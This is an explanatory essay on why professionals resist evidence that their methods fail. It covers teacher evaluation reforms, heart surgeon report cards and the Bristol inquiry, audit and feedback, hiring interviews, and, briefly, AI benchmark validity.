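Most of the teachers' organized resistance fits a defense of jobs at least as well as a defense of self-image. While New York was running its trial, the unions persuaded the state legislature to bar schools from basing tenure decisions on pupils' test data, a law the state repealed in 2010. In December 2008, the district still gave the scores to all principals with pupils in the tested grades. The law protected teachers from being denied tenure over low scores, but not from the embarrassment of their principals seeing those scores.

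The reforms also put people off becoming teachers. *Teacher Accountability Reforms and the Supply and Quality of New Teachers* (Kraft, Brunner and colleagues, 2019) found that fewer people obtained new teaching licenses after states introduced the reforms. Prospective teachers have no classroom record to defend, so denial of a bad result can't explain a decision not to teach. Kraft and colleagues suggest lower job security, satisfaction and autonomy as likely causes.

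Pride probably made the scores more hurtful, and it may have helped some teachers dismiss scores that were accurate. To measure the effect of pride, researchers would need to know how teachers react to a low score that nobody else sees and that has no consequences for them. The disputes in New York and Houston did not separate the effect of pride from the effects of publicity and possible penalties.

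### The retreat from the reforms

The federal government had pushed states into the reforms with a $4.35 billion grant competition called Race to the Top. It also offered them exemptions from an older school law if they changed their evaluation systems. Congress ended this pressure in December 2015 by passing the Every Student Succeeds Act, which left teacher evaluation to the states.

Nobody yet knew whether the reforms had worked nationally. States had started them in different years, so Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, compared changes in pupils' results in states that had begun with changes in states that had not. They found no effect on test results, high school graduation or college enrollment. The final version, published in 2025, rules out average gains as small as 0.017 standard deviations in test results and 1.2 percentage points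 in graduation and enrollment.

Bleiberg and colleagues suggest several reasons. Unions challenged the new systems in more than a dozen states, and some states complied only formally. Principals had little time to observe teachers and often knew too little about a subject to give useful advice. Teachers felt less satisfied and less secure in their jobs, but their pay did not rise to compensate. The researchers estimate that teacher evaluation costs roughly $2 billion a year.

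An early version of the study came out in late 2021, according to the Albert Shanker Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire*. Congress had changed course six years earlier, so it can't have been acting on this finding. Its retreat was a political decision that the evidence later supported, and in 2026 states still make the choice.

Supporters of the reforms can point to two states and four districts, including Washington and Dallas, that a teacher-quality group had singled out as models. Bleiberg and colleagues found gains there of about 0.09 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.07 in English. But the group had chosen these places partly because their results were improving, and other states with similar rules on paper saw no gain. A state that keeps its system because it believes its own version works is making the same argument that many school officials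 made for D.A.R.E.

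## Report cards for surgeons and hospitals

Surgeons, like teachers, can look bad because they take on difficult cases. Several American states publish death rates for individual heart surgeons, adjusted for how sick the patients were. A bad rating can reduce a surgeon's income and hurt their pride, and one economist has tried to measure which matters more.

### Adjusting for how sick the patients were

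The most closely studied report cards cover coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery of the heart. Each surgeon receives a risk-adjusted mortality rate:

risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

A surgeon's expected deaths are the number of their patients who would have died if an average surgeon in the state had operated instead. Statisticians use the records of all the state's bypass patients to estimate how age, heart failure, kidney dialysis and other factors affect a patient's chance of dying. They then add up the estimated chances for each surgeon's patients.

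Suppose a surgeon performs 200 operations and 8 patients die. The model predicted 5 deaths, and the statewide death rate is 2 percent. The surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 8 ÷ 5 × 2 = 3.2 percent. This is lower than the raw rate of 4 percent because the patients were sicker than average, but it is still well above the statewide rate.

Luck could easily explain the difference. A surgeon of exactly average skill with the same patients would have 8 or more deaths about 13 percent of the time. The probability of having at least a given number of deaths by chance falls below 5 percent only at 10 deaths, twice the expected number. If the same rates continued over 1,000 operations, with 40 deaths instead of the expected 25, the probability would be about 0.3 percent.

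### New York and Pennsylvania

New York began reporting these rates in 1989. Pennsylvania's first widely available report card came out in May 1998 and covered operations from 1994 and 1995. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad 2013) reports that the average Pennsylvania surgeon's rate fell from 3.42 percent in 1994 to 2 percent in 2003.

Better surgery may not explain all of that fall. Pennsylvania's method recalculates expected deaths from each period's own patients, so it can compare surgeons but can't show whether patients in general became healthier. Angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery without open-heart surgery, was also replacing many bypass operations. But Robert Steinbrook reviewed the medical evidence from New York and other states in 2006 and concluded that publishing death rates had contributed to the decline in deaths.

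David Dranove and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in 2003. They compared heart patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with those in places that didn't. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals and surgeons, but they also led surgeons to avoid sicker patients. Treatment used more resources, outcomes were worse, and the report cards did more harm than good over the period studied.

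In a survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63 percent of surgeons admitted they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, the heart specialists who refer patients for surgery, 59 percent said they had difficulty finding a surgeon for such patients.

Surveys also suggested that the reports had little influence on the choice of surgeon. Studies of where patients actually went found a larger but still small effect. Kolstad warns that doctors' survey answers may have depended on whether they approved of the reports, which were controversial.

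Report cards could also lower death rates by driving out the worst surgeons. Many of the Pennsylvania surgeons with the worst ratings in 1995 were no longer in the state's data by 2000, but neither were many of those with the best. Some may have retired or moved away, so this is not clear evidence that bad ratings ended careers.

### Income or pride

If surgeons cared only about income, a report card would affect their work only by changing how many patients they could expect. Kolstad tested this by measuring how much financial pressure the report card put on each Pennsylvania surgeon and how much the surgeon could learn from it about his or her standing.

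To measure financial pressure, he modeled how patients chose among the surgeons in their region, based on travel distance, each surgeon's recent death rate and published rating, and the cardiologist's influence. He compared choices before and after the 1998 report card to predict how many patients each surgeon would gain or lose. A typical surgeon operated on about 30 patients per quarter. Among surgeons expected to lose patients, the predicted loss averaged 1.3 per quarter, and among those expected to gain them, the gain averaged 2.5. An extra operation brought in about $6,900 in profit, shared between the surgeon and the hospital, so the losses averaged about $35,000 a year and the gains about $69,000.

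To measure the news, Kolstad assumed that surgeons already knew how many of their patients had died, but not how many deaths to expect. Surgeons with the same raw death rate could therefore learn quite different things, as in this example with a statewide rate of 3 percent:

| | Healthier patients | Average patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw death rate | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Expected death rate | 2% | 3% | 4% |
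| Risk-adjusted rate | 4.5% | 3% | 2.25% |
| What the surgeon learns | Worse than it seemed | Nothing new | Better than it seemed |

Kolstad measured news as the difference between a surgeon's raw and adjusted rates. This difference had almost no relation to later changes in the surgeon's number of patients, so it was unlikely to reflect financial pressure. But it measures threat imperfectly. The surgeon with 8 deaths in 200 operations would count as having received good news, because the adjusted rate of 3.2 percent was lower than the raw rate of 4 percent, even though the report card also showed a rate above the state average.

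Surgeons who learned that they were doing worse than they had thought then improved by about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more than those who learned nothing new. Surgeons who received very good news also seemed to improve, but this effect shrank when Kolstad took their earlier death rates into account. He then used his estimates to predict how far death rates would have fallen between 1994–95 and 2000 under different conditions:

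| What surgeons responded to | Predicted fall, in percentage points | Part due to the report card |
|---|---|---|
| No report card | 0.07 | None |
| Only patient demand | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Only news about their own standing | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Surgeons therefore responded nearly four times as strongly to news about their standing as to patient demand. An earlier draft, *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2010), put the ratio at three, so the exact figure depends on the details of the model.

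Surgeons who received bad news could have lowered their death rates by turning away risky patients. Kolstad found some evidence that they did. The surgeons with the worst news treated fewer patients with conditions such as diabetes, which the state recorded but did not use when adjusting death rates for patient risk. But these conditions barely predicted death, and he calculated that avoiding such patients could explain only about 5 percent of the group's improvement. He could not test whether surgeons also avoided patients with risks that nobody had recorded.

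Luck is a more serious problem, because an unusually high death rate tends to fall the next time whatever the surgeon does. When Kolstad took earlier death rates into account, the estimated response to the worst news dropped from about 2.5 percentage points to about 0.6. He also had to leave out surgeons missing from the later data, some of whom may have given up surgery or left the state without ever accepting their rating.

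Kolstad calls the response to news intrinsic motivation, but he uses the term for every motive other than profit, which could include embarrassment in front of colleagues as well as a private wish to do good work. He also notes that heart surgeons may be unusual, because exams and rankings during medical training get doctors used to comparing themselves with others.

Even so, many of the surgeons who received bad results improved, contrary to what self-enhancement theory would suggest. Improving is another way to protect a good opinion of oneself. It may have helped that the criticism was of individual surgeons and not of surgery as a method, so those with bad results had better colleagues to learn from.

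Whole hospitals sometimes responded well too. Kolstad describes a New York teaching hospital that already reviewed its own cases carefully. The state's report card showed that its patients were healthier than the staff believed, so its death rate was worse than it looked. The hospital investigated and changed its practices, and its risk-adjusted death rate fell.

### Children's heart surgery in Bristol

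Doctors at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England also had figures showing that too many of their patients were dying, but its surgeons continued operating for years. The hospital was one of a few national centers for heart surgery on babies. Its surgeons' own table showed that 32.2 percent of babies under one died after open-heart surgery between 1984 and 1989, compared with 21.2 percent nationally. The hospital's rate fell to 12.8 percent in 1990 but rose to 30 percent in 1991.

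Stephen Bolsin, an anesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, noticed that operations took much longer than at his previous hospital. In 1992 he and a colleague, Andrew Black, began to tabulate the results for 233 children who had had open-heart surgery in 1991 and 1992. They found worryingly high death rates for three types of heart defect. The BRI Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*, part of the report of a later public inquiry, lists the many people Bolsin approached. They included:

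| Person | What Bolsin did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| John Roylance, chief executive | Wrote in 1990 that the death rate was among the highest in the country | Took the letter to be about the hospital's application for self-governing status |
| Cedric Prys-Roberts, professor of anesthesia | Raised concerns from 1989 and later showed him data | Advised him to keep accurate records, and said he had spoken to Roylance |
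| John Farndon, professor of surgery | Raised concerns in early 1993 | Advised him to check the data and share them with the surgeons |
| John Vann Jones, head of cardiac services | Showed him figures in November 1993 | Questioned some of them and expected him to come back |
| Peter Doyle, Department of Health | Gave him the data in an envelope in a taxi in July 1994 | Filed it without looking, but wrote to ask what the hospital was doing |

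Some of these people had good reason to be cautious. The figures that Vann Jones questioned did contain an error, for which Bolsin later apologized. Bolsin also didn't show his data to the surgeons, because he feared losing access to the records. One of the surgeons, James Wisheart, told the inquiry that he first heard of the data in February 1995, though two professors said they had shown him figures in December 1993.

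People also avoided the subject when they had the chance to discuss it, which fits Argyris's description of undiscussable subjects. In April 1994 the head of anesthesia arranged a private dinner for Wisheart, Bolsin and a professor of cardiac surgery who shared Bolsin's concerns. He asked whether anyone was worried about the children's operations, and neither Bolsin nor the professor replied. Three days later Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

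Wisheart, one of the surgeons, was also the hospital's medical director, so outside questions about the surgery often came back to him. When a health service official passed on a parent's concerns in 1992, Wisheart drafted a reassuring reply for Roylance to send. In 1994 he advised Roylance to tell Doyle that the problem was limited to one procedure.

In January 1995 the doctors met to decide whether the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, should perform a complex operation on an 18-month-old boy, Joshua Loveday. They agreed there was no clinical reason to cancel, although Bolsin objected on other grounds. The boy died the next day. Doyle then urged the hospital to stop operating on infants, and two outside experts reviewed the service. The hospital agreed to postpone complex operations until a new surgeon arrived that May, and to send urgent cases elsewhere.

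The public inquiry reported in 2001. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Summary* estimates that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have died at a typical English center. It describes Bristol as "awash with data" and its staff as dedicated people, some of whom lacked insight. A "club culture" gave a few people too much control. Bristol was short of money, but so were other centers that had better results.

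Pride is only part of the explanation. Dhasmana could clearly respond to bad results. He suspended one operation on newborns in 1992 after five babies had died, went to Birmingham for training, and gave the operation up the next year when he was still dissatisfied. But the hospital's annual reports went to people who had no obligation to act on them, and the Royal College of Surgeons and a national advisory group each thought someone else was monitoring quality. Farndon had relied on the surgeons' participation in a national audit, which he called "a secure mechanism" in evidence quoted in the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Annex A Chapter 28*.

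Death rates fell sharply after the new surgeon arrived. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, struck Wisheart and Roylance off the medical register and banned Dhasmana from operating on children for three years. The inquiry made almost 200 recommendations, including regular checks on doctors' competence, publication of performance data, independent monitoring and a duty to be open with patients about errors.

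### Audit and feedback

Many hospitals and health systems now measure how often doctors follow recommended practice and tell them the results. Researchers call this audit and feedback, and they have tested it far more thoroughly than public report cards. The latest review from Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research, covers 292 randomized trials published up to June 2020.

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) found that feedback raised the use of recommended practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points. If 60 percent of patients were receiving the recommended treatment, for example, about 66 percent would receive it afterwards. The median improvement was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline. According to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, three earlier Cochrane reviews had also found generally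 small gains.

Feedback worked better when doctors had more room to improve, and when it:

- covered the individual doctor and not just the team
- compared the doctor with top performers or a fixed standard
- involved a local colleague whom the doctor already knew
- allowed for discussion
- came with a specific plan for improvement.

Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. Repeated feedback had smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected.

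In trials, doctors respond better on average to individual scores that compare them with the best of their colleagues than to other feedback. If threatened pride were the main obstacle, they should respond worst to such scores. But most of the trials concerned prescribing or ordering tests, which doctors can change without learning a new skill and may take less personally than surgery.

### When doctors dispute their scores

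Interview studies help explain why feedback often fails. *Model depicting aspects of audit and feedback that impact physicians' acceptance* (Payne and Hysong, 2016) analyzed interviews with 12 doctors at US veterans' hospitals. One said that the first step after a bad result was to look for grounds to rebut it. Another asked better-scoring colleagues what they were doing differently. Ten of the 12 felt that the system penalized them unfairly, for instance when patients skipped blood tests the doctor had ordered.

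In *How to Make Feedback More Effective?*, Webster, Patel and colleagues (2016) showed a sample report to 11 Canadian specialists who perform colonoscopies. Some predicted that pride would lead colleagues with low scores to attack the measurements. Many also thought pride would make doctors who were used to being at the top work to get back there.

*Audit and group feedback in nursing home physician groups* (Yeung, Albers and colleagues, 2025) draws on recordings of 15 meetings at which Dutch nursing home doctors discussed their group's antibiotic prescribing. The best-performing groups were particularly positive about the data. Doctors doubted the figures when they didn't recognize their own practice in them, and groups often attributed low scores to faulty data or the choices of temporary staff.

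For *General practitioners' perspectives on barriers and facilitators of the implementation* (2026), El Azrak, Bocquier and colleagues interviewed 10 French family doctors from the group whose antibiotic prescribing was furthest from national guidelines. Some blamed local outbreaks or distrusted the sender, the national health insurance system, which they feared might use the scores to punish them. Others misread the measures. One doctor approved of a target for limiting the winter rise in prescriptions because she thought it allowed for more prescriptions in winter. El Azrak and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that some doctors reject scores that conflict with their belief that they prescribe well. Like the Canadian specialists, these doctors discussed invented figures in their interviews, so neither study could show how someone reacts to an accurate score of their own.

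Many of the complaints are reasonable. Half of the veterans' doctors said reviewers looked at too few patient records. A doctor who gives the right care 80 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of scoring 60 percent or lower if the reviewer checks 10 records, but almost no chance if the reviewer checks 100. Doctors also have reasonable complaints when the measure ignores how sick their patients are, depends on something they can't control, or conflicts with another respected guideline.

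The same objections are less convincing from someone who raises them only after a low score, since a small sample makes high scores unreliable too. The Dutch meetings seem to fit this pattern partly, although groups with low scores may also have had more errors in their data. A hospital could learn more by asking doctors to judge a measure before they see their own results.

Organizations should also test the objections that staff raise to an evaluation. Doctors in Bristol explained their results by saying that they treated unusually difficult cases. This was plausible when they had only one year's figures, which a few complex operations could distort, but by 1989 several years of combined data showed the same pattern. The inquiry's experts later excluded the two riskiest types of operation and still found that Bristol's results were worse than elsewhere, but some Bristol clinicians continued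 to blame the mix of cases.

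## Hiring interviews and evidence-based management

In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students, whom the school had already rejected, largely because of how they came across in faculty interviews. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012) reports that after medical school and a year of further training, these students and the ones the school had preferred did not differ meaningfully in grades, clinical work, honors or dropout rates.

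Unlike a surgeon's bad report card, which reflects on one person, the Houston result discredited interviewing as a method. Many people take criticism of interviews personally because they think of themselves as good judges of character.

### Expert judgment and formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' forecasts (clinical prediction) with those of simple statistical formulas (statistical prediction) in about 20 studies. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, had predicted things such as academic success or violent behavior. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the experts had.

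Later reviews mostly agreed. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons and found that only 8 clearly favored the experts, while about half were ties. In his 2011 book, Kahneman wrote that formulas won about 60 percent of comparisons and tied the rest (quoted in Junk, *Intuition vs. Science*, 2012). He counts a tie as a win for the formula because formulas are normally much cheaper than experts.

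Experts predict less accurately than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each score, and built a formula that applied those weights the same way every time. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on, even though they used no additional information.

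Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies skilled professionals, was more impressed by intuition than Kahneman was. He had seen fire commanders make good decisions without comparing options, and other researchers had found nurses who could spot dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests detected them. He and Kahneman agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation is predictable and people have had a chance to learn its patterns. Interviewers get too little feedback to learn those patterns.

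### How well interviews and tests predict job performance

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, every applicant answers similar job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. For two decades, the standard figures for comparing these methods came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that many of those figures were too high.

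The mistake concerned a correction for range restriction. Suppose a firm hires only applicants who scored in the top half on a test. Scores vary much less among its employees than among its applicants, so they correlate less with performance. Researchers who have data only on employees therefore adjust the correlation upward, in this case by about two-thirds.

But in about 80 percent of the studies, researchers had given the test to people the firm had already hired without using it. Their scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so the right correction is usually under 10 percent. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction to every study.

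Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the old and new estimates of predictive validity in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column below converts the new estimates into the chance of picking the better of two applicants.

| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Level that nine settings in ten exceed | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
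|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | 63% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | 61% |
| Mental ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 56% |

The chances in the last column come from a formula that assumes scores and performance both follow bell curves:

chance = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

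Here r is the predictive validity, and the formula applies to two applicants chosen at random. A coin toss would pick the better one 50 percent of the time, so an unstructured interview adds 6 percentage points. The chance of picking the better applicant also depends on how far apart their interview scores are. If one scores two standard deviations higher in a structured interview, that person is the better worker 74 percent of the time. If the gap is half a standard deviation, the figure is 56 percent.

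A small advantage in interview accuracy matters more when there are many applicants. If a firm hires the highest scorer out of ten, it can expect that person to be 0.65 standard deviations better than the average applicant with structured interviews, and 0.29 with unstructured ones.

Most of the dispute over the new estimates concerns mental ability tests. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran defended the old figure, which rested on Hunter's analysis of government test data. Hunter had estimated that scores varied about 50 percent more among applicants than among employees. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered that the same method gave a difference of only 6 percent in newer data on about 38,000 people. Other critics pointed out that most of the studies rely on supervisors' ratings, which may be a poor measure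 of performance. Sackett and colleagues accepted this, and agreed that ability tests may better predict how well people learn in training.

The validity estimate for ability tests may fall further. The studies behind the old estimate are all at least 50 years old, and a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century puts the figure at .23. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *Selection tests work better than we think they do* that the usual figures understate how useful tests are. Their proposed adjustment would raise the figures for every method without changing their order, but *Operational validity correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* disputes it. Structured interviews beat unstructured ones on both the 1998 and the new estimates.

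### Why a worthless interview feels useful

Dana and colleagues asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for a semester. The interviewers also saw the student's earlier grade average, and the researchers told them it was the best statistical predictor. Most interviewers then predicted the grade average of a second student they had not interviewed.

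Some interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers. Halfway through, their interviewee secretly began to answer at random, saying yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet and no if they didn't.

Predictions made without an interview had a correlation of .61 with the students' actual grades, compared with .31 for predictions made after an interview. The students' earlier grades alone had a correlation of .65. The interviewers had those earlier grades and would have predicted better by copying them. Interviewers who heard random answers found the interview as useful as the others did, rating it 3.3 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.0 and 3.1 in the two groups that heard honest answers.

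Dana and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to give less weight to good information. They attribute the interviewers' satisfaction to sensemaking. After a surprising answer, interviewers can revise their story about the candidate or ask another question until the answers seem to fit together, and this coherence makes them feel they have learned about the candidate.

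The evidence for sensemaking is stronger than the evidence that interviews do harm. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews, and their predictions were about as accurate as those made without an interview (.28 and .26). When the researchers combined the two experiments, predictions were still better without interviews, but the experiments involved only 15 sets of grades and no professional interviewers. The illusion also recurred. When viewers learned that half the recordings contained random answers, 19 of the 32 who had watched one thought it was genuine. In a third study, 57 percent of 169 students expected a random interview to produce better predictions than no interview at all.

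These results are a problem for the self-image explanation. The students had no careers as interviewers to defend, and nobody had told them that interviews don't work, but they believed in interviews anyway. Professionals may have the same illusion, with pride added. In Annie Duke's *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, Kahneman says that when he and Amos Tversky began to study judgment in 1969, most psychologists blamed errors on people's motives, while he and Tversky compared them to optical illusions. Such an illusion would persist even if the interviewer had nothing to lose by giving it up.

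### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happens when managers can ignore a job test. They followed 15 firms that had begun testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier version by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. In another draft, Hoffman and colleagues report that testing increased job tenure by about 15 percent.

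Managers could still hire people the test did not recommend. Those who did so most made worse hires than other managers, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If they had been overruling the test because they noticed something it missed, their hires should have been at least as good as everyone else's. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and that these firms would do better to give them less discretion.

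Managers who often overruled the test may have differed in other ways that made workers leave, since the firms did not choose at random which managers would overrule it. Length of stay is also only one sign of a good hire. The study does not show why managers ignored the recommendations. Some may have trusted their own judgment of applicants, while others may have been doing a friend a favor.

### What managers know and what they believe

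Many managers have never heard of this research, so pride can't be their reason for ignoring it. In 2002 Sara Rynes, Amy Colbert and Kenneth Brown published a survey in which 959 human resources professionals marked 35 statements about research findings true or false. The respondents got 57 percent right on average, not much better than guessing, and their beliefs differed most from the research on hiring.

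Rynes later decided that ignorance was only part of the problem. In *When the "Best Available Evidence" Doesn't Win* (2018), Rynes, Colbert and O'Boyle argue that people often know what most studies have found and choose not to believe it. They blame growing distrust of academics and the emotions people feel when a finding threatens their cherished beliefs, self-image, self-interest or social identity. Their article is an editorial that draws on other people's research. It doesn't measure how much self-image and self-interest each contribute, so it supports the idea that self-image matters but not that it matters most.

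In 2008, Scott Highhouse, a psychologist who studies hiring decisions, cited studies in which human resources executives had the most faith in unstructured interviews even when they knew that the evidence favored structured methods. He traced this to two mistaken beliefs. One is that a good enough judge could predict performance almost perfectly, which makes a test with a validity of .3 or .4 look like a failure. The other is that experience makes people better at judging applicants. A manager who believes this may avoid tests because relying on one would make the manager look less expert. The motive is partly pride, but it is also practical for managers whose jobs depend on looking expert.

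Researchers who study hiring also had to accept bad news about their own work. Sackett and colleagues admitted they had used the faulty correction themselves and taught it to their students. A reviewer for the journal that published their paper asked why they hadn't written it 40 years earlier. Some consultants were disappointed because they would have to tell clients they had overstated the value of their tests, and because they now had computer scientists as competitors. Others were relieved because they had never been able to match the old figures in their own studies and had wondered what they were doing wrong.

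It may have helped that the profession could still sell its methods after the correction. Sackett and colleagues calculated that combinations of common methods still have an average validity of .47, compared with .51 on the old figures. An interviewer who gives up unstructured interviews loses more than the profession did.

### The case for evidence-based management

In 2006 the Stanford professors Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued for evidence-based management, in which managers make decisions more like good doctors do. They wrote that too many managers copy other firms, follow fashions or repeat what worked for them before. They wanted leaders to ask for the evidence behind each proposal, check its logic and run small trials before making large changes.

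Critics answer that an average from hundreds of studies may not hold in a particular firm, and Sackett and colleagues' figures support this. The validity of structured interviews falls between .18 and .66 in 80 percent of settings, so the weakest ones predict no better than an average unstructured interview. If validity follows a bell curve for both kinds of interview, an unstructured interview from one randomly chosen setting would predict better than a structured one from another about 18 percent of the time. In their reply to critics, Sackett and colleagues describe averages as a "road map" for finding promising methods, not as an estimate for any one employer.

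This is a good reason for a firm to test its own interviews, but a weak reason to keep unstructured ones without testing them. A small firm may not be able to test them well. If it compared the interview scores and later performance of 50 new employees, a true validity of .42 could easily appear as anything from .16 to .63. Without better data of its own, the firm should probably start by assuming its interviews have average validity.

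The evidence can also change after managers have adopted it. In the 2002 survey, fewer than one in five respondents correctly rejected the statement that conscientiousness predicts job performance better than intelligence. The new validity figures are .31 for ability tests (.23 in this century's studies) and .21 for conscientiousness. The majority were still wrong, but by much less than the survey implied, and a firm that had built its hiring around ability tests would have been relying on an exaggerated number.

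Trish Reay, Whitney Berta and Melanie Kohn reviewed the literature on evidence-based management in 2009 and found mostly opinion and anecdote, and no solid evidence that the approach improves an organization's performance. The evidence for structured interviews is good, but it doesn't show that teaching managers to read research will make a company more successful. The study of hiring tests comes closer to showing this, but it covers firms that adopted one particular tool, which their managers could use without understanding any research.

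### Two episodes in the Israeli army

In 1955 Kahneman was a lieutenant in the Israeli army's psychology branch, where he helped assess candidates for officer training. In one exercise, eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge and who gave up, and felt they were seeing each man's true nature.

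Every few months the officer school told Kahneman and his fellow assessor how their candidates had done, and each time their forecasts were little better than guesses. They were "downcast for a while", he writes, but another group arrived the next day and they assessed it in the same way, with almost as much confidence as before. He coined the phrase "illusion of validity" for this confidence. The assessors believed the statistics, and Kahneman mentions routine and orders but does not describe anyone making excuses. The two were too junior to abolish the exercise, and he does not explain why their superiors kept it.

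The army also asked Kahneman to design a new interview for combat recruits. He later called the old one "almost useless" for predicting how well recruits would do, according to Business Insider. Its interviewers talked with each recruit, formed an impression and gave a final score. Kahneman had just read Meehl's book, so he chose six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each. Interviewers had to score one trait before going on to the next, so that an early impression would not affect the other scores.

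The interviewers, whom the army had picked for their high intelligence, were furious. Kahneman told Duke that they found the method "almost humiliating", and one complained that he was turning them into robots. He offered a compromise in which they would complete all six ratings by his procedure, then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

When performance data came in a few months later, the new interview had predicted performance much better than the old one. To Kahneman's surprise, the closing judgment was as accurate as the average of the six ratings and added information beyond them. The army combined the two in its final score, and Kahneman believed it was still using much the same interview 68 years later. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman*, he also reported that the army found the system led to better assignments.

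Suppose the average rating and the closing judgment each had a validity of .30 and correlated .50 with each other. Averaging them would raise the validity to about .35, because some of their errors would cancel out. If the closing judgment had been pure noise, averaging would have lowered the validity to .21. The compromise could therefore have made the predictions much less accurate, and Kahneman learned that it had not done so only because the army checked.

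He is the main source for both stories and told them decades later. No other group of interviewers used the six ratings without the closing judgment. The episode can't show that the concession won the interviewers over, since they were soldiers and had to obey orders. An experiment that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2018 gives the idea some support. People were more willing to rely on an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Most of these people had no professional reputation at stake, so they may simply have liked having some control.

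If pride was the obstacle in the army, the compromise addressed it without requiring anyone to claim that the old interview had worked. The interviewers still used their judgment, but they had to collect the facts first, and their judgment could not override the six ratings. By contrast, the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study could reject a test's recommendation. An employer could copy the army by asking managers for a final rating, giving it a fixed weight, and later checking whether it had improved the predictions.

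## How AI developers respond to evidence against their own tests and methods

An interviewer may wait years to learn whether a new employee was a good choice. An AI company can run a model through thousands of test questions in an afternoon, so its staff get more evidence about their work, and sooner. If slow feedback were the main reason professionals keep bad methods, AI developers should drop theirs quickly.

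A failed safety test mostly counts against one model, which the company can retrain or hold back. Evidence that a benchmark is invalid or that a research method does not work reflects badly on all the staff who rely on that benchmark or method. If the self-image explanation is right, staff will resist such evidence more than they resist a failed safety test.

There is little direct evidence about developers' motives. Researchers have interviewed small numbers of people who build or use benchmarks, but outsiders mostly see what companies disclose. A company that quietly ignored a finding would leave little trace, so the public record probably makes developers look more responsive than they are.

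### Weak benchmarks and private tests

Many benchmarks may not accurately measure the qualities they are named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts recorded what quality each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it contained, how its creators scored the answers and what they concluded.

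About 78 percent of the articles defined the quality their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Counting the articles that gave no definition, about 59 percent of the benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of what they measured. The problem is common in safety testing, where people disagree about what counts as "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

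Benchmarks that borrow questions from human exams can also mislead. Some reuse AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model solves 74.9 percent of 500 tasks and another solves 80.9 percent. If their failures were unrelated, the margin of error on the six-point gap would be about five points. Comparing the models task by task would usually narrow the margin, but a lead of one or two points on a benchmark of this size may well be due to chance.

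These percentages are approximate because two experts who reviewed the same article agreed only moderately. They also cover only published research, not the tests that companies keep private.

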